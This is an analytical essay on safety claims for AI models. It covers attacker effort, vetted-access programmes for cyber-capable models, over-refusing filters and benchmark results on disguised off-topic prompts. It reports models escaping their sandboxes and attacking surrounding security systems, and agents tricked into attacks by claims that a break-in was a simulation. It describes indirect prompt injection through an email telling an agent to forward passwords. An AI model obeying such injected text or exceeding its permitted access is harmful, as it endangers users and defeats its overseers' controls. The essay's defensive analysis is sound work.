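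Better tools are a separate problem, because they reduce the work an attack takes. The Gothenburg students tried thousands of passwords a second with a program they had not written. Attackers can now have a language model write and revise jailbreaks. Suppose such a tool lets a team do ten hours' work in one. At the highest success rate consistent with the twelve-team test, 200 hours would then count as 2,000, and the chance of success would rise from 22% to 92%, although the assistant had not changed.

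Developers can give the red team the best tools available and repeat the test when better ones appear. Attackers' resources are better measured in money than in hours, because the price of an attack reflects the tools that do part of the work. These prices soon go out of date, so a developer who writes "withstands attackers with $14,000" into its system's operating domain should add the date and retest when computing or attack software gets much cheaper.

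### Can anybody refute a security claim?

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a protective measure is *necessary*. If a bank drops a measure and nothing happens, the measure's supporters can say that the attack is still to come. People can therefore use experience to justify adding measures, but never to justify removing them.

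Definitions based on a threat model still make claims that can be refuted. "No novice will breach this assistant within 200 hours" claims that the safeguards are *sufficient*, and Herley accepts that one success refutes such a claim. A developer could rescue the claim afterwards by deciding that the successful attacker was no novice, so the developer has to fix the description of the attacker before the test. A claim that gives a probability, such as a 22% chance of success, is harder to refute because a single success is compatible with it, but repeated successes can refute it.

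Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, expect some attacks to succeed and judge a safety argument by how well the system deals with them. They add each new attack to the argument as a counterclaim, which stays there until the developer has an answer. They also count a harmless user who triggers a forbidden answer by accident as an adversary. This avoids guessing at motives but makes it impossible to say how hard an adversary will try.

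Herley's objection applies more strongly to the threat model itself. Suppose a developer adds a filter because some novices might persist for five months, and the filter refuses thousands of honest questions. If no attack follows, the filter may have deterred the novices, or there may never have been any. A developer can use the uplift formula to calculate that a filter does more harm than good, but the result depends on expert guesses about how many patient novices exist. Two experts who disagree about that number could still disagree after ten years without an attack, and the filter would keep refusing the nurse's questions during that time.

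## Limiting who may send inputs

A hospital could give only its nurses accounts on an assistant with looser filters. A nurse who asked about a lethal dose would get an answer, while a poisoner without an account couldn't use the assistant to ask the same question. The hospital would identify users by their logins, because the question alone doesn't show who is asking.

In a restricted-access definition of an operating domain, the developer states who may send the model inputs and claims safety only for inputs from those people, without changing the model. If attackers send a share s of all prompts and succeed on a fraction q of them, they add s × q to the failure rate. Filters and refusals lower q, while restricting access lowers s so that inputs again come mostly from people who aren't looking for failures.

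Suppose a million people want to use an assistant and 100 of them are poisoners. An identity check admits 95% of the honest applicants and 2% of the poisoners. This lets in two poisoners and reduces their share of users from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 475,000. A developer who fears a single dangerous answer still has to worry about those two. Even if twelve expert teams have tried and failed, each poisoner's chance of success could be as high as 22%, and at that rate the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. The check also turns away about 50,000 honest people.

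Restricting access also changes what counts as a failure. An assistant that writes working attack code for a stranger has failed, but a bank's own security testers may need that code. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumed that each input has one correct label. The question about the lethal dose has no such label by itself, but each pair of question and user does.

### Identity checks and vetted users

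An account ban slows an attacker only as much as opening a new account does. The attacker in the earlier example of account bans needed 60 accounts. If an account requires only an email address, he can open them all in an afternoon. If each one requires a passport and a live photograph of its owner, he needs 60 people willing to let him use their identities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts.

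Anthropic offers one model with two operating domains. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights (the model's learned parameters), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to the public. It will look for flaws in source code, but its filters pass some requests, including those for exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), to less capable Opus models. Mythos has looser filters in cybersecurity and biology, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic had explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a post about an earlier programme for defenders, that a wider release needed highly robust safeguards, which, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

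Version 5.2 of both models followed on 9 November. It keeps the same split, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then Anthropic had replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three levels, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
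|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

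Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations in the two upper tiers also attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to monitor for misuse. Its biology safeguards stay in place in every tier.

An attacker can try repeatedly to pass such a check, just as he can try many prompts. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. A poisoner with a 2% chance of admission each time who applied every week for a year would have a 65% chance of getting in. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer may recognise a name or a forged certificate from an earlier application. But if applicants can keep trying, a low rate of wrong admissions has the same weakness as a low failure rate.

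Testing also gets harder as the number of users shrinks. If 25 people each send 100 prompts a day, they produce 30,000 prompts in 12 days, but in the worst case these count as only 25 independent observations. In that case, if none of the prompts causes a failure, the failure rate is at most 11%, with 95% confidence. Vetted users will also reword requests that a filter blocks by mistake, as the nurse did.

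OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities first, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write an exploit even to prove that a flaw exists, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

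The testers include the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the group fits the claim. OpenAI also sorts public users by risk, and the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts rated higher risk. The operating domain then depends on a user's history, which gives a patient attacker a reason to behave well before asking for what he wants.

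### Products that accept only certain requests

A company can also let anyone send inputs but restrict what they may ask. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models stay within an assigned task. They gave each model written instructions to act as one of 21 specialised assistants. The instructions listed permitted and forbidden topics, included rules for resisting manipulation and gave examples of good refusals.

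Each assistant then received 50 questions on its topic and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The researchers also had a Llama model rewrite every off-topic question to look relevant to the assistant's task while still asking the same thing. They repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. The table gives the English results for five of the larger models.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
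|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

A railway company that tested Qwen-3 with plain off-topic questions would find that it answered fewer than 1 in 100. It would answer 71 in 100 of the disguised versions. Mistral was much better at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was meant to answer. The model that wrote the disguised versions was never given an assistant's replies, so it could not search for wording that worked. A user who reworded his question after each refusal would probably succeed more often.

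The models' forbidden answers were help with exam questions. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may be open to more harmful requests. Their experiment doesn't test this, and a model that strays off topic may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The experiment does show that written instructions are a weak way to enforce an ODD. Adding text that pointed the model back to its instructions raised refusals by up to 41% on Llama-3.3, which the researchers describe as a first step.

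Ordinary code can enforce a limit more reliably, as the railway company's form does with its fixed list of stations. Anthropic applies the same idea to businesses that want to build on its vetted programme. A firm's own staff may use the model on a client's behalf if the client never prompts it and sees only work the staff have reviewed. A firm may also apply to sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Firms can't yet get approval for products that let customers write prompts.

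Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Customers on the Enterprise plan can run it on Mythos 5.2 even if they are outside the vetted programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They can use the model to find flaws, but they have no text box in which to ask it for anything else.

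### Safety as a property of the setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the general argument for such arrangements in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender will use it to sell shoes or steal passwords. Because the harm depends on facts outside the text, training on the text alone can't make the model safe. They concluded that defences belong mainly where the harm would occur, for example in the filters that scan incoming email.

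The operational design domain (ODD) of a restricted-access system has to include its users, just as an aircraft's ODD includes the weather. This view is consistent with *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, in which Heidy Khlaaf proposes writing ODDs for general AI systems.

For example, Fable and Mythos share a model, and the question of whether it is safe to release has two answers. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that the first versions' safeguards were a configuration Anthropic applied when the model ran, separate from its weights.

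The argument has two limits. Some safety is a property of the model itself, because a model that can't write an exploit can't write one for anyone in any setting. And a claim about a system in its setting is only as reliable as someone's control over that setting.

### Copies, stolen logins and insiders

A developer who publishes a model's weights completely gives up control over who may send it inputs. Anthropic would lose that control if someone stole the weights that Fable and Mythos share. Distillation transfers a model's abilities to another model more slowly, and Anthropic warns that somebody could release those abilities without adequate safeguards.

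An attacker with a stolen login can use the model without having a copy of it. Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at sign-in and, for programs that connect automatically, keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. That is too short for a project that takes a novice months, but it may be long enough to get one exploit. From 15 December 2026, the lowest tier will no longer accept these keys, and its users will need a form of sign-in that resists fake login pages. On Team plans, approval covers every user, so the person using the model may not be the one Anthropic checked.

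Insiders can pass the checks honestly and misuse the tool later. A tester with a valid account may take a bribe, or quarrel with his employer and turn the tool against it. The programme therefore also depends on monitoring what users do. Anthropic doesn't offer the programme to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated alarms.

The model is a poor judge of who has permission. Hackers persuaded the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, that a break-in was a simulation and used the agent to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Red-team applicants must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance,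 but an insider can lie about whether a later test was approved.

### Agents that read what outsiders write

Suppose a vetted engineer asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. The program places her request in the model's input and adds the text of 40 messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a line telling the agent to forward her saved passwords. The model receives both the request and the stranger's line in the same stream of text, and has to distinguish the instruction from the text it should only summarise. If it follows the stranger's line, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. Vetting the engineer does not prevent this, because the stranger needs only her email address to get text into the model's input.

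A restricted-access definition for an agent has to cover everyone who can put text where the agent will read it. If the agent browses the web, that includes anyone who can comment on a page it opens. Even if the list of account holders is short and carefully checked, inputs can come from people who aren't on it.

Vetting can even make injection more rewarding for attackers. If a stranger hides a request for an exploit in text that a public Fable account reads, Fable's filters apply. If the same text reaches an approved red team's inbox, looser filters apply, and the agent there may have tools for breaking into systems.

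Nasr and colleagues' adaptive searches against agents were attacks of this kind. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. The ranking helps compare models, but it doesn't show how many attempts a determined stranger would need to succeed.

An operator can restore the restriction on who can send inputs by limiting what the agent reads. A hospital assistant that reads only the hospital's own drug database takes inputs from the pharmacists who maintain it and the nurses who query it. This restriction fails if someone pastes in a patient's email. The operator can also limit what the agent does. Claude Security reads code that may include files from outside contributors, any of whom could hide an instruction in a comment. But a person reviews the patches it suggests, so a harmful patch would also have to get past the reviewer.

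An agent can still cause harm when its users and documents are trusted. OpenAI treats harm that a model causes without a malicious user as a separate path to a serious cyber incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried those routes in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Identity checks would not have changed either result.

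### Honest people outside the gate

Some people can't pass the check whatever their purpose. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a year in business and at least two certified testers to get Red Team Access. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply only for the lowest tier.

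Governments can further limit who may send inputs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls also affected foreign nationals on H-1B work visas at American AI firms, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) traces the controls to a jailbreak that a new filter blocks "in over 99% of cases". Engineers could therefore lose access because of their nationality after someone else found a jailbreak.

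Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a commercial drawback of restricting access. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and the AI companies help decide who gets it. A rejected firm can do little except apply again.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request from someone outside the programmes, an older Opus model answers it instead, which is more useful to a nurse than a refusal. Anthropic has also made the blocks rarer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported a cut of about 85% in biology blocks in August, and Help Net Security reported a further fall of about 55% in all blocks between versions 5.1 and 5.2. These are the company's own counts. Fewer blocks can also result from a looser rule rather than a more accurate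 filter, and part of the earlier fall in cybersecurity blocks came from letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws.

In the invented example, the identity check turned away about 510 honest people for every poisoner it stopped. That would be absurd for an assistant that answers questions about timetables. If the model finds flaws in software, the people turned away include some maintainers of software that attackers want to break into, and the flaws they would have found stay unfixed for longer.
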